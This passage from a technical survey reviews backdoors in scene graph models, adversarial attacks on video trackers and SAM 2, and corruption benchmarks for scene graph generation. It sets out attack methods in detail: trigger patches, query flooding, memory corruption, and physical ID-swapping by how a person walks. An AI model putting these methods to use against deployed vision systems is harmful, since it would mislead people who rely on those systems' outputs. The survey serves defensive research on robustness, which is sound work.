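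Interpretability researchers call this technique activation patching, where "patching" means replacing the model's internal values, not adding a patch to the image. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that inserting clean values into a corrupted run and inserting corrupted values into a clean run test different things. Chang and colleagues did the first, and their result shows that these backdoors, as trained, need the trace of the patch in r. It does not show that this trace is enough, because the object vectors came from the same image and may also have to carry some sign of the patch. Chang and colleagues do not describe the opposite experiment, which would put the r from the image with the patch into a clean run and check whether the false relations appear.

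They did vary the replacement by degrees, using a mixture of the two vectors:

r_α = (1 − α) · r_patch + α · r_clean

As α rose from 0 to 1, net success fell in all three models, and recall for the other relations generally improved. This trend makes it less likely that the full replacement stopped the attack through accidental disruption.

Another experiment on Relationformer replaced r in progressively more of the layers that compute it. The largest effect came when the replacement reached the fifth layer, so the trace of the patch does not build up evenly across the layers.

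#### Where the models look

Attention weights are a second kind of evidence. They show how much each part of the image contributes when the model computes r. Over 1,000 images, the backdoored model gave 7.7% of this attention to the area of the patch, compared with 0.17% for the clean OvSGTR. A square of 32 by 32 pixels covers about the same share of a 1,000 by 600 pixel image as the clean model's 0.17%, so the clean model seems to have treated the patch like any other piece of background.

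In Relationformer, the share rose from 0.44% to 15.3% in the second-to-last layer but fell slightly in the last, from 0.63% to 0.57%, so inspecting only the last layer would have missed the increase. The increase is consistent with the results of the layer-by-layer replacement, but attention is weaker evidence than replacement because a model can attend to a region without that region affecting the output.

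#### Training without the route

Chang and colleagues also inserted the clean r during training, so that the model could not learn to use the trigger through it. The three models reacted differently:

- The open-vocabulary OvSGTR hardly learned the backdoor. Net success was close to zero, but normal performance also fell considerably.
- The closed-set OvSGTR learned it anyway. Net success stayed high, at a substantial cost to normal performance.
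- Relationformer kept most of both its attack success and its normal performance, and some scores even improved.

The global route therefore carries the backdoor when it is available, but in two of the three models the backdoor used another route when it was not. The object vectors are the most obvious alternative. In Relationformer, the objects' representations exchange information with each other and with r, and all of them draw on the image, so information about the patch could reach the car's vector too. Chang and colleagues speculate that this is harder in OvSGTR because it mixes image and text features throughout, and a signal hidden in the object features would disturb its normal predictions.

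These results make it less likely that the design alone explains the vulnerability. According to Shit and colleagues' figures, removing r from Relationformer would lower recall by about two points, and an attacker who controls the training could probably still plant the backdoor. For the same reason, a video model such as STTran is not necessarily safe, even though its pair vectors have no component for the whole image.

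### Why the replacement cannot serve as a defence

Replacing r stops the attack almost completely but requires a clean copy of the same image. Researchers have one in the laboratory because they added the patch themselves, but a system in use receives only the patched image. If its operator also had the clean image, it would make more sense to run the model on that instead.

An operator could instead insert an r from a different image, or an average over many images. This would remove the trace of the patch, but also the information r provides about the actual scene. Chang and colleagues did not test this or any other defence.

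Checks designed for object detectors may not help much either. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes DistScan, which runs a detector on clean images and compares how often it predicts each object class with how often the class occurs in the training data. A large difference suggests a backdoor. DistScan classified 96.99% of 288 detectors correctly on average, with the threshold set to the value that worked best on those detectors. But it compares only object classes, and the poisoned images in Chang and colleagues' attack have correct object labels, so it may find no difference. A version that counted predicates might detect the closed-set models trained on poisoned images alone, because those models overused "in front of" on clean images. The full attack on OvSGTR had a false activation of 0.0%, so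 it would leave much less to detect.

Fine-tuning on clean data is another common precaution. Chan and colleagues found that it did not remove their backdoors from object detectors. Nobody has yet reported whether it would remove a backdoor that changes only relations.

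## Attacks that confuse which object is which over time

In video, a tracker gives each object a number and carries it from frame to frame. An attacker can target these numbers, which still images lack. If an attack swaps two people's numbers, the graph can be right in every frame and still describe something that never happened.

### A handover that never happened

In an invented clip of 100 frames, a woman holds a cup while a man stands next to her with empty hands. The tracker numbers the woman as person 1 and the man as person 2. The relation classifier makes no mistakes, but the tracker swaps the two numbers in frames 41 to 50 and then swaps them back.

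| Frames | In the scene | In the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | the woman holds the cup | (person 1, holding, cup) |
| 41–50 | the woman holds the cup | (person 2, holding, cup) |
| 51–100 | the woman holds the cup | (person 1, holding, cup) |

A program that looks for events in this graph would report that the woman gave the man the cup and then took it back. If the numbers never swapped back, it would report a single handover and attribute the woman's later actions to the man.

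Frame-by-frame recall misses the error because in all 100 frames the graph has a correctly boxed person holding a correctly boxed cup.

The effect also depends on how the system builds its graph. The pipeline in *Learning to Evolve Scenes*, which merges frame graphs and keeps every relation, would show both people holding the cup for the whole time span. STTran builds no tracks, so it has no track numbers to swap, but its output doesn't record whether the same person holds the cup throughout.

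Four recent studies attacked trackers or video segmentation, but none built a scene graph. The false handover is therefore an inference from how scene graphs use tracks, and the studies give no figure for how often it would happen.

### Swapping two people by walking

Many trackers use a two-stage approach called tracking by detection. A detector first draws boxes around the objects in the new frame. For each existing track, a Kalman filter then predicts where the box should be from the object's earlier position and speed. The tracker pairs boxes with tracks to minimize the total distance between the boxes and the predictions. Some trackers also compare the objects' appearance.

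Jia and colleagues were the first to attack this kind of tracking, in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (2020). They altered the image with a patch that made the detector shift an object's box against its direction of travel. The old track drifted away from the object, which eventually received a new number. Wang, Man and colleagues point out in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) that Jia and colleagues showed this only on digital images with a single tracked object.

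In Wang and colleagues' own attack, the attacker is a person or vehicle in the scene that misleads the Kalman filter through its movement, without tampering with the image. In one version, the attacker walks quickly up behind another person and stops abruptly. The filter predicts that the attacker will keep going, so the predicted position is close to the other person.

Suppose the woman does this to the man, and let the distance be 1 minus the overlap between a box and a prediction. With invented numbers, the tracker compares two pairings:

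| Pairing | Woman's box | Man's box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 from track 1 | 0.3 from track 2 | 1.1 |
| Swapped | 0.3 from track 2 | 0.5 from track 1 | 0.8 |

The man's box is closer to his own track than to the woman's, but the tracker assigns him her track because the swapped pairing has the lower total distance. It then updates each track with the wrong person's position, so its next predictions also follow the wrong people.

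In a driving simulator, an attack counted as successful if the tracker swapped two objects' ID numbers and they stayed swapped. An attacker who calculated each step of a path in real time succeeded every time against SORT, a simple tracker whose workings the attacker knew. Paths calculated the same way, still for SORT, succeeded up to 93% of the time against five more advanced trackers, three of which also compare appearance. In real-world tests, people who followed a simple rule about when to stop or speed up succeeded up to 45% of the time, under a looser standard that required only one of the two ID numbers to move to the other person.

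This attack comes closest to what the false handover requires, because it moves one person's identity to another. A robust detector would not prevent it, since the bounding boxes are correct. The same swap could presumably happen by accident when someone stops suddenly next to another person.

### Scoring detection and identity separately

Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) combines a score for finding objects, DetA, with a score for keeping their identities, AssA. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, give the formula as

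HOTA = √(DetA · AssA)

for a given overlap threshold between predicted and annotated boxes. The reported score is an average over many thresholds.

Detection accuracy is

DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

where TP is the number of correct detections, FN the number of missed objects and FP the number of false detections.

Association accuracy starts from the correct detections. Each one links a real object to a track and receives the score

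TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

TPA counts the frames in which that object and that track are matched. FNA counts the object's other frames, and FPA counts the track's other frames. AssA is the average of these scores.

In the cup example, DetA for the two people is 100%. 90% of the detections have the usual number and score 90 / (90 + 10 + 10), or 0.82. The other 10% score 10 / (10 + 90 + 90), or 0.05. AssA is therefore 74% and HOTA is 86%. If the numbers swapped halfway through and never swapped back, AssA would be 33% and HOTA would be 58%.

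A low AssA score alone doesn't show that the tracker swapped people's identities, because the score also falls when the tracker gives people new ID numbers. If both people received new numbers halfway through, AssA would be 50%.

### Trackers that carry queries from frame to frame

Newer trackers combine detection and matching in one network. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacks five of these trackers.

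For each person it follows, such a tracker stores a track query, a list of numbers that encodes the person's appearance and movement. For each new frame, the network processes the image together with these queries and a set of empty queries for newcomers. The woman keeps her number because her query produces her new box. An update step then turns the result into her query for the next frame. Two of the trackers, MeMOTR and Samba, also keep a longer memory.

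The direction of a person's query vector h_t in frame t encodes who the person is. As long as tracking works, this direction hardly changes between frames, so the cosine similarity between h_t and h_(t−1) stays close to 1.

Bouzidi and colleagues designed two attacks on this mechanism:

- *Query flooding* exploits the limit on how many queries a tracker can carry forward. The perturbation raises the confidence of unused queries until they displace those of real people. Two further terms in the loss make the false queries match real people's positions and resemble the queries of people in the previous frame, so that a false track might take over a real identity.
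- *Memory corruption* pushes the similarity between h_t and h_(t−1) towards zero, so that the tracker can no longer connect a person with their own past. It also tries to shrink the queries themselves to zero.

The attacker has the model's weights and changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. Calculating a perturbation takes 50 steps, or about three seconds per frame on the graphics card used, which is too slow for a live stream.

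The main tests used MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos with about 21 people per frame. The table shows each score before and after query flooding:

| Tracker | HOTA | DetA | AssA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.63 → 45.90 | 49.90 → 51.40 | 70.38 → 42.17 |
| MOTRv2 | 59.96 → 39.29 | 49.15 → 31.68 | 74.71 → 49.96 |
| MeMOTR | 67.35 → 41.41 | 57.87 → 34.83 | 79.60 → 50.03 |
| Samba | 62.91 → 45.53 | 50.58 → 32.71 | 79.37 → 64.37 |
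| CO-MOT | 58.16 → 37.26 | 46.22 → 27.43 | 74.87 → 51.93 |

MOTR still detected people as well as before but could no longer keep track of who was who. The other four lost more than a third of their detection accuracy, so for them flooding was at least as much an attack on detection as on association. Memory corruption mainly harmed association in Samba, where AssA fell by 27 points and DetA by only 5.

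#### How much depends on the new attack

MOTR is vulnerable to attacks other than query flooding. When Bouzidi and colleagues tried Daedalus, an older attack that makes a detector report many false objects, MOTR's HOTA fell to 45.85. Two older attacks on trackers lowered it to between 46 and 47, and even a generic untargeted attack lowered it to 49.90. MOTR may lose identities under almost any strong perturbation.

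Bouzidi and colleagues argue that attacks designed for two-stage trackers work poorly on query-based trackers. This holds for Samba, whose HOTA was 54.40 under Daedalus, one such attack, and 45.53 under query flooding. On MOTRv2, however, Daedalus did as much damage as query flooding.

They also removed parts of each attack to see which ones mattered. The part most relevant to a scene graph makes false queries resemble real people, which could move an identity to something else. Removing it weakened the attack on CO-MOT and MeMOTR, where HOTA was 1.7 and 0.5 points higher, but slightly strengthened it on Samba. There is therefore little sign that false tracks took over real identities.

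The part of the memory attack that separates people from their own past mattered much more. When Bouzidi and colleagues removed it, Samba's HOTA under attack rose from 48.04 to 61.63, close to its clean score. They also found that the entries stored in MeMOTR's memory were clearly different from one another before the attack but about equally similar afterwards.

These attacks seem mainly to break tracks. If the tracker loses the woman and later finds her again as person 7, the graph shows person 1 holding the cup and then person 7 holding it. This could also look like a handover, but person 1 has vanished from the scene. A program could avoid the mistake by requiring both people to be present when the cup changes hands.

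#### Attackers with less access

A perturbation computed on one tracker often did much less damage to another. When three frames were attacked instead of one, flooding computed on MeMOTR itself lowered MeMOTR's HOTA to 29.10, but flooding computed on MOTR lowered it only to 60.31. Perturbations did more damage across trackers with related designs.

Bouzidi and colleagues also simulated attacks on the camera itself, using sound that shakes its stabiliser and blurs the image, or electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes. Simulated stripes over three frames lowered MOTR's HOTA to 42.81 when optimised for memory corruption, but MOTRv2's only to 53.52. They based the simulation on measurements of physical cameras but did not test the attack on a real camera.

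### Losing an object that a user has marked

SAM 2 is a segmentation model that follows a single object through a video. A user marks the object in the first frame, and the model outlines it in later frames using a memory of earlier ones. A scene graph system could use these outlines as its tracks.

Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026), in *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, tried to make SAM 2 follow something other than the target object. During optimisation, their attack runs the model on a clean and a perturbed copy of the video and looks for regions that compete with the target. These include areas that resemble the target, alternative outlines that the model generated but did not select, and areas outside the target that receive attention. The perturbation then makes the model less likely to outline the target and more likely to outline the strongest competitors.

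Two versions of the attack were tested on 104 clips of 100 frames each. One adds the same pattern to every frame, changing pixel values by up to 8 out of 255. The other changes only the first frame, by up to 4 out of 255.

| Measure | Clean | Every frame | First frame only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with the object | 0.836 | 0.420 | 0.076 |
| Outline misses the object entirely | 0.7% | 10.8% | 9.3% |
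| No outline at all | 0.4% | 15.8% | 65.7% |

The last two rows are shares of the frames in which the object is visible. With the first-frame attack, SAM 2 marked the object as absent in about two thirds of these frames and outlined something else in fewer than one in ten. So even an attack built around competing objects mostly made the target disappear from the output. In a scene graph, the attack would probably remove relations with the cup in most cases and only occasionally create a relation with the wrong object. Some of the wrong outlines may also cover background rather than another object.

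The perturbations also worked well on several other trackers, where the first-frame attack left an average overlap of at most 0.192. But those trackers use the same SAM 2 weights and differ mainly in how they manage memory, so this was an easier test of transfer than testing on unrelated models.

### How earlier frames repair or spread an error

If a detector misses the cup in one frame, a two-stage tracker can predict where it should be and resume tracking it in the next. This makes it hard to affect the tracker by hiding an object only occasionally. Wang and colleagues cite Jia and colleagues' finding that a hiding attack must succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds of video at 30 frames per second.

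An attack on every frame can overwhelm this protection, as Wu and colleagues showed with two-stage trackers. They altered digital images from a driving simulator and attacked only the detector, mainly to make it report many small false objects. They improved the perturbation by one step per frame over 300 frames. The first few frames contained few false objects and hardly affected tracking. Over the whole test, HOTA fell from 53–56 to 15–17 for trackers with a YOLOv3 detector and to 25–27 for those with YOLOv4.

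Another measure, which compares all errors with the number of annotated objects, fell as low as −772.6%, or almost nine errors per annotated object. Wu and colleagues do not report DetA and AssA separately, so it is unclear how much of the damage affected identities.

A single pattern computed for all frames was less effective, partly because the false objects were mostly birds or chairs, which a system that tracks vehicles can discard. A scene graph of a room would probably include chairs, so this filter would not help there.

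Spreading starts when an error changes what the tracker remembers. Suppose a memory m combines its old contents with the latest query:

m_t = 0.8 · m_(t−1) + 0.2 · h_t

One corrupted query makes up 20% of the memory at first. After five clean frames its share falls to about 7%, so averaging reduces the error. But if the corrupted memory makes the tracker lose the person, the tracker adds no clean queries and the memory cannot recover.

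Bouzidi and colleagues show a case like this with MeMOTR. They perturbed frame 10 of a video, and the tracker lost everyone in frame 11. Although the later frames were clean, it did not start new tracks until frame 25. A gap this short would hardly lower the average score of a video with hundreds of frames, so the large drops on MOT17 suggest that other interruptions lasted longer or that the attack occurred repeatedly.

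An error in the first frame is especially damaging in SAM 2 because the user identifies the object only in that frame. This probably explains why changing that frame alone did more damage than a stronger perturbation in every frame, although the two attacks' patterns were also optimised differently.

### Cleaning up the image before tracking

Input transformations are a simple defence. The operator slightly changes each frame before it reaches the tracker, in the hope of disrupting the perturbation while leaving people recognisable. Bouzidi and colleagues tested three:

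- *Colour jitter* (CJ) randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- *Spatial smoothing* (SS) blurs the frame slightly, which removes some fine detail.
- *Gaussian noise* (GN) adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 25 on the scale of 255, three times the attacker's limit.

The three had similar effects. The table gives HOTA on MOT17 with whichever worked best:

| Tracker | Clean | Flooding | Flooding, with defence | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, with defence |
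|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 58.63 | 45.90 | 47.18 | 45.89 | 46.38 |
| MOTRv2 | 59.96 | 39.29 | 53.19 | 46.76 | 53.35 |
| MeMOTR | 67.35 | 41.41 | 63.39 | 41.56 | 57.13 |
| Samba | 62.91 | 45.53 | 56.16 | 48.04 | 50.97 |
| CO-MOT | 58.16 | 37.26 | 53.42 | 41.73 | 53.54 |

Under flooding, MOTRv2 recovered about two thirds of its loss and MeMOTR recovered 85%, but MOTR recovered only about a point. Memory corruption was harder to undo on all five trackers, and Samba recovered only a fifth of its loss.

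Under flooding, smoothing raised MOTR's AssA, which measures how well it keeps identities, from 42.17 to 48.43. Its HOTA rose only slightly because its DetA fell from 51.40 to 47.26. HOTA may therefore somewhat understate the defence's usefulness for a scene graph that has to distinguish two people.

Bouzidi and colleagues think MOTR recovers so little because the perturbation is deeply embedded in its features. The transformations themselves may also harm MOTR, since so many kinds of perturbation lower its score. The results don't include a test of the transformations on clean video, which would help to settle this and show how much the defence lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking.

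A more serious limitation is that the attacker did not adapt to the defence. Bouzidi and colleagues applied the transformations to perturbations computed for an undefended tracker. An attacker who expected colour changes, blur or noise could include them in the optimisation, as designers of printed patches do with changes in lighting. The recovery in the table is therefore probably a best case.

Gebremedhin and colleagues recomputed their attack for each defended version of SAM 2. They tested additional training on attacked videos and giving less weight to memories in which the model had low confidence. With both defences, average overlap rose from 0.420 to 0.532 when the attack covered every frame. When it changed only the first frame, overlap rose from 0.076 to 0.133, still far below the clean score of 0.836.

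## Weather, noise and glare in still-image scene graphs

Fog, sensor noise and sun glare can damage a scene graph without any attacker. To measure the effect, *HiKER-SGG* (Zhang, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024) introduced VG-C, a benchmark made by applying 20 kinds of corruption to Visual Genome images, along with a model of the same name built to cope with them. *Robo-SGG* (Lv, Fu and colleagues, 2025) later introduced an add-on for existing models and a second benchmark, GQA-C, made in the same way. Both teams trained their models only on clean images, and all their tests used still images.

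### Twenty corruptions at five severities

A program generates each corrupted image from a clean one, so the original annotation still applies and any change in score comes from the corruption. Fifteen of the 20 kinds come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers:

- three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse)
- four kinds of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom)
- snow, frost and fog
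- changes in brightness and contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Zhang and colleagues added sun glare, water drops on the lens, wildfire smoke, rain and dust.

Noise and fog affect the whole image. *WeatherReasonSeg* (2026), a different benchmark, generates fog with the atmospheric scattering model, which in its usual form is

I = J · t + A · (1 − t)

where J is the clean pixel, A the brightness of the fog and t the share of light that gets through. Suppose a dark cup has a brightness of 50 and the table behind it 200. With A = 230 and t = 0.4, they become 158 and 218, so the difference between them shrinks from 150 to 60. Snow also covers the whole image, but as bright specks of different sizes, unevenly spread.

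Sun glare and water drops affect only part of an image. They can hide a cup but leave the person and table beside it visible, so the graph may lose all of the cup's relations and keep the rest.

Severity is a setting from 1 to 5, where higher levels make a corruption stronger. The levels are only comparable within one kind of corruption, since level 3 fog may do more or less harm than level 3 noise.

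### HiKER-SGG: from coarse classes to fine ones

HiKER-SGG starts with a standard object detector, Faster R-CNN. It creates a node for each detected object and a node for each pair of objects, which uses image features from the region around both.

A second graph contains general knowledge. It has a node for each of the 150 object classes and 50 predicates, and edges for facts such as "man wears shirt". Above these are nodes for broader groups. A clustering algorithm forms the groups by merging classes with a high similarity, which is a weighted sum of two terms:

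cos(e_i, e_j) and R_ij + R_ji

The first compares the word embeddings of the two class names. The second measures how often Neural Motifs confuses the two classes. For example, "boy", "girl", "child" and "kid" end up in one group.

The model then links each detected object to several possible classes, weighted by the detector's predictions. In three rounds of message passing, every node updates its features using those of its neighbours, and the model recalculates the link weights after each round. The model can therefore label a blurred object "cup" partly because a person and a table are next to it. The same connections could presumably spread an error too. For example, if glare made the detector favour "phone", the messages could then favour relations that suit phones.

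Finally, the model predicts classes from coarse to fine. For a predicate, it computes

P(predicate) = P(broad group) · P(narrower group | broad group) · P(predicate | narrower group)

The model classifies objects the same way. If glare hides a cat's face, the model may still give "animal" a probability of 0.9 and then only need to distinguish between animals. But no class can be more probable than its group, so if "animal" drops to 0.2, "cat" cannot exceed 0.2, even if the remaining details look like a cat's.

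A further step shifts general predicates such as "on" to specific ones such as "standing on". Lv and colleagues show a noisy image in which HiKER-SGG reported a laptop as "sitting on" a table, and they accept only "on" as correct. This counts as an error on the benchmark, although few people would call the relation false.

The hierarchy seems to help more with predicate groups than with exact predicates. EB-Net is essentially HiKER-SGG without the hierarchy and the shift to specific predicates. On clean images with correct objects, HiKER-SGG's mR@100 was 7.2 points higher than EB-Net's for the broadest groups, but only 2.0 points higher for exact predicates.

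### Predicate scores under different corruptions

Zhang and colleagues compared HiKER-SGG with EB-Net and GB-Net, an older model that also uses a knowledge graph. The table gives PredCls mR@100 as a percentage, with one predicate allowed per pair. The last column divides HiKER-SGG's score by its clean score, a ratio that *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls relative robustness.

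| Images | GB-Net | EB-Net | HiKER-SGG | Share HiKER-SGG keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.9 | 39.2 | 41.2 | |
| Fog | 19.1 | 36.1 | 39.9 | 97% |
| Rain | 18.1 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 95% |
| Water drops | 16.1 | 31.0 | 35.4 | 86% |
| Sun glare | 16.1 | 31.4 | 34.9 | 85% |
| Gaussian noise | 14.8 | 28.7 | 32.7 | 79% |
| Changed contrast | 14.4 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 75% |
| Glass blur | 15.1 | 27.1 | 30.4 | 74% |
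| Average of all 20 | 16.3 | 31.0 | 35.1 | 85% |

On corrupted images, GB-Net kept an average of 78% of its clean-image score and EB-Net kept 79%. HiKER-SGG led EB-Net by 2.0 points on clean images and 4.1 on corrupted ones, so about half of its lead under corruption already existed on clean images.

The mildest and worst corruptions, fog and glass blur, both affect the whole image, and the local corruptions fell between them. But Zhang and colleagues do not state how severe the corruptions were in these tests. PredCls also probably understates the harm done by glare and water drops, because the model is given a hidden cup's correct label and can often guess its relation from that.

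### Robo-SGG: normalised features and box positions

Lv and colleagues assume that a corruption changes an image's appearance but not where its objects are. Their add-on is therefore designed to remove the change in appearance and rely more on the layout.

The first step is instance normalisation. A detector's feature map consists of many channels, each with one value for every position in the image. For each channel, the model subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

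b = (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, an invented channel with values 2, 4, 4 and 6 normalises to −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If fog halves the values and adds 5, they become 6, 7, 7 and 8, but normalisation removes the shift completely and gives the same four numbers.

Local corruption is harder to remove. If glare raises only the last value, from 6 to 20, the channel normalises to −0.76, −0.48, −0.48 and 1.72. The glare remains, and the normalised values at the three positions without glare change too.

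Normalisation can also remove useful structure, so the second step puts some of it back. The model takes the difference R between the features before and after normalisation, and adds it back near the centres of the objects' boxes:

f′ = f_norm + Σ_i A_i ∘ R

The weights A_i decrease with distance from the centre of object i. R also contains whatever the corruption added, so restoring the structure may also bring back some of the glare on the cup.

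The third step encodes the box coordinates of each object, and for each pair also the offset and distance between the boxes. A gate z, between 0 and 1, mixes this layout code f_C with the visual features f:

f′ = (1 − z) ∘ f_C + z ∘ f

The model computes z from the visual features, so it can learn to rely less on them when they look unreliable. The average gate value fell from 0.65 at the lowest severity of Gaussian noise to 0.52 at the highest, according to Papernotes' *Robo-SGG*, an unofficial summary of a later version of the paper.

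### Most of the loss comes from object labels

Lv and colleagues tested several models with and without the add-on. The table gives mR@50 on clean images and its average over the 20 corruptions, both in per cent, with the share of the clean score kept under corruption in brackets. VTransE and DPL are two more models that detect objects before relating them.

| Model | PredCls | SGCls | SGDet |
|---|---|---|---|
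| Neural Motifs | 14.6 → 12.6 (86%) | 11.3 → 4.5 (40%) | 7.2 → 2.8 (39%) |
| with Robo-SGG | 14.6 → 13.2 (90%) | 11.4 → 4.9 (43%) | 7.1 → 2.9 (41%) |
| VTransE | 14.7 → 12.1 (82%) | 12.6 → 4.6 (37%) | 7.7 → 2.9 (38%) |
| with Robo-SGG | 14.9 → 13.2 (89%) | 12.4 → 4.9 (40%) | 7.8 → 3.0 (38%) |
| DPL | 25.5 → 24.5 (96%) | 17.7 → 7.2 (41%) | 12.8 → 4.8 (38%) |
| with Robo-SGG | 25.7 → 24.8 (96%) | 19.4 → 7.8 (40%) | 13.1 → 5.1 (39%) |
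| HiKER-SGG | 39.3 → 32.6 (83%) | 20.3 → 3.5 (17%) | not tested |
| with Robo-SGG | 40.8 → 33.8 (83%) | 21.5 → 3.7 (17%) | not tested |

On corrupted images, the models kept at least 82% of their clean scores when given correct boxes and labels, but at most 43% when they had to label the objects themselves. Wrong labels therefore seem to lower scores much more than the corruption's direct effect on predicates does.

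A moderate rise in label errors could explain this, because a triplet needs two correct object labels. Suppose Neural Motifs labels each object correctly 68% as often as on clean images, and its errors are independent. Both labels are then correct 46% as often (0.68 squared). Multiplying that by the 86% kept in PredCls gives the observed 40%.

Corruption seems to reduce scores by only a slightly larger proportion when the model must also find the boxes. Neural Motifs' SGDet score was 64% of its SGCls score on clean images and 62% on corrupted ones. Zhang and colleagues report that Faster R-CNN still found nearly half of the annotated boxes in corrupted images, but they give no figure for clean images.

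*Fix Where It Fails* (2026) traces each missed triplet to the model component that lost it. The three models it examines, including REACT++ and R1-SGG, lose the most triplets at the step that pairs objects. Comparing this breakdown for clean and foggy versions of the same images would show whether fog mainly affects labels, pairs or predicates.

These recall scores again leave out the false relations that a corruption adds. The study of vision-language models mentioned above also measures how often a model gives the same answer for the clean and the corrupted image. Comparing the scene graphs of a clean and a foggy image in a similar way would at least show which edges appeared with the fog.

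#### How much Robo-SGG adds

The add-on made Neural Motifs and VTransE somewhat more robust, particularly in PredCls. For DPL and HiKER-SGG, it raised scores on clean and corrupted images by similar proportions, so their relative robustness hardly changed.

The add-on also has an advantage in PredCls and SGCls, because they supply the correct boxes and so a perfect layout. In SGDet, where the boxes come from the corrupted image, it improved results by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The abstract of *Robo-SGG*, as revised for a 2026 conference, claims relative improvements of 6.3%, 11.1% and 8.0% in the three settings. These match the 2025 figures for VCTree, an older model, where they correspond to gains of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 points.

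Some of the published numbers cannot be right. VCTree's corrupted SGCls score is 5.4% for the top 50 relations and 5.0% for the top 100, but the top 100 include the top 50, so the score cannot fall. For EGTR, which predicts objects and relations together, Lv and colleagues report that R@20 under corruption rose from 5.8% to 8.9%, which would be an improvement of 53%, not the 13.2% they state.

HiKER-SGG's SGCls scores are also doubtful. Lv and colleagues report a corrupted mR@100 of 7.1%, twice its mR@50, although the two are nearly equal on clean images. Zhang and colleagues put the figure for scene graph models at about 11%. Even 11% would be about half of HiKER-SGG's clean score of 21.4%, so the conclusion about labels still holds.

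Results in PredCls were similar on GQA-C, which has 200 object classes and 100 predicates. Without the add-on, Neural Motifs' mR@20 fell from 20.5% on clean images to 16.0% on corrupted ones, retaining 78% of its clean score. With the add-on, it fell from 21.7% to 17.8%, retaining 82%.

When Lv and colleagues raised the severity of Gaussian noise from level 1 to level 5, the add-on's average relative gain over three baselines in SGCls rose from 4.6% to 28.2%. Part of this rise comes from dividing by lower baseline scores, since scores fell as the noise got stronger. According to Papernotes, the averages over all 20 corruptions were also measured at level 5, which would make them a worst case for weather and noise.

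Another option is to clean the image first. On motion-blurred images, a denoising model raised HiKER-SGG's SGCls mR@100 from 1.5% to 1.7%, but increased the time per image from 1.75 to 43.65 seconds. Robo-SGG took 1.79 seconds and reached 2.2%, which is still only about a tenth of the score on clean images.

### Corruption scores and optimised attacks

Corruption tests and attacks measure different quantities. If S is the model's score on an image x, these are

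- under corruption: the average of S(c(x)) over the 20 corruptions c
- under attack: the minimum of S(x + δ) over all perturbations δ within the limit ε

A model can have a high average score across many perturbations and still fail on one of them. Weather and noise tests also cover different changes from adversarial tests. Dense fog alters pixels by far more than 8 out of 255, while an optimised perturbation can form patterns that no weather produces. In Nguyen and colleagues' detector tests, computed perturbations did more damage than random noise of equal strength.

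The designs of Robo-SGG and HiKER-SGG give little reason to expect their robustness to weather, noise and glare to extend to adversarial attacks. One could still argue that these corruptions and attacks are forms of the same problem. *MT3* (2021), which concerns models that adapt to each test image, describes adversarial perturbations as an intentional distribution shift, so a model that copes with shifts in general might also cope with attacks.

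Instance normalisation removes changes in a channel's mean and spread, so an attacker could look for a perturbation that leaves both the same. If the four values in the earlier example changed from 2, 4, 4, 6 to 6, 4, 4, 2, normalisation would preserve the change in full. HiKER-SGG depends on the broad group remaining recognisable. Its 2023 workshop paper justifies this by noting that corruptions often affect only fine details. An attacker with the model's weights could target the broad group directly, which would limit the probability of every correct class within it.

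Zhang and colleagues argue that their setting is harder than that of LogicDef, a defence against patches, because corruption can occur anywhere and affect an unknown number of objects. They are right about the location, but nobody positions glare to do the most damage, as an attacker could with a patch.

Neither team attacked its models, and as of late 2026 no study appears to have tested a scene graph model against both corruptions and optimised attacks. *The Unseen Adversaries* combined the two for detectors.

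*AdvScene* (2026) offers a more controlled way to combine them. It reconstructs a real scene in 3D from photographs, attaches an optimised patch to a surface, and renders the scene under different viewing conditions to find where the patch works and fails. Researchers could run a scene graph model on such images with and without the patch, then compare the two graphs to separate the relations that the patch changed from those that the viewing conditions had already changed.

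## The same corruptions in video scene graphs

A video model can use neighbouring frames to interpret a corrupted one. If glare briefly hides a cup, the frames before and after may still show it in a person's hand. But fog and sensor noise usually affect every frame, so the neighbouring frames may be no clearer, and a wrong label can carry over from one frame to the next.

Peddi and colleagues measured the overall effect by corrupting the test videos of Action Genome. They tested two video models, STTran and DSGDetr, each trained both the ordinary way and with ImparTail, their own method, which gives rare predicates more influence.

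### How the two models use other frames

STTran, by Cong and colleagues, labels the objects in each frame separately and uses other frames only to predict relations. It first combines the relation features of all the person-object pairs within each frame, then combines features across frames.

DSGDetr comes from *Exploiting Long-Term Dependencies for Generating Dynamic Scene Graphs* (2021) and builds on STTran's code, with the same type of detector. It also uses other frames to label the objects. A tracker follows each object, and an attention network combines the object's features along the track before the model chooses a label. In simplified form, the new feature for frame t is

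v̂_t = Σ_s a_ts · v_s

where v_s is the object's feature in frame s and the weights a_ts add up to 1. If glare ruins the cup in one of four frames and the weights are equal, three quarters of the average still comes from clear frames. If noise affects all four, every term in the sum is degraded.

In the original tests on clean video, DSGDetr's R@10 was about 10% higher than STTran's in SGCls and 20 to 30% higher in SGDet. When Peddi and colleagues retrained both models, DSGDetr's advantage in SGCls was only 6 to 8%. Their baselines were somewhat weaker because they could not fully match the published scores. STTran's R@20 in SGDet, for example, was 29.4%, compared with 34.1% in the original paper.

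### The corrupted test videos

Most of the corruptions are the same kinds that Zhang and colleagues applied to still images. Peddi and colleagues give the number as 16 in the main text and 15 in the appendix.

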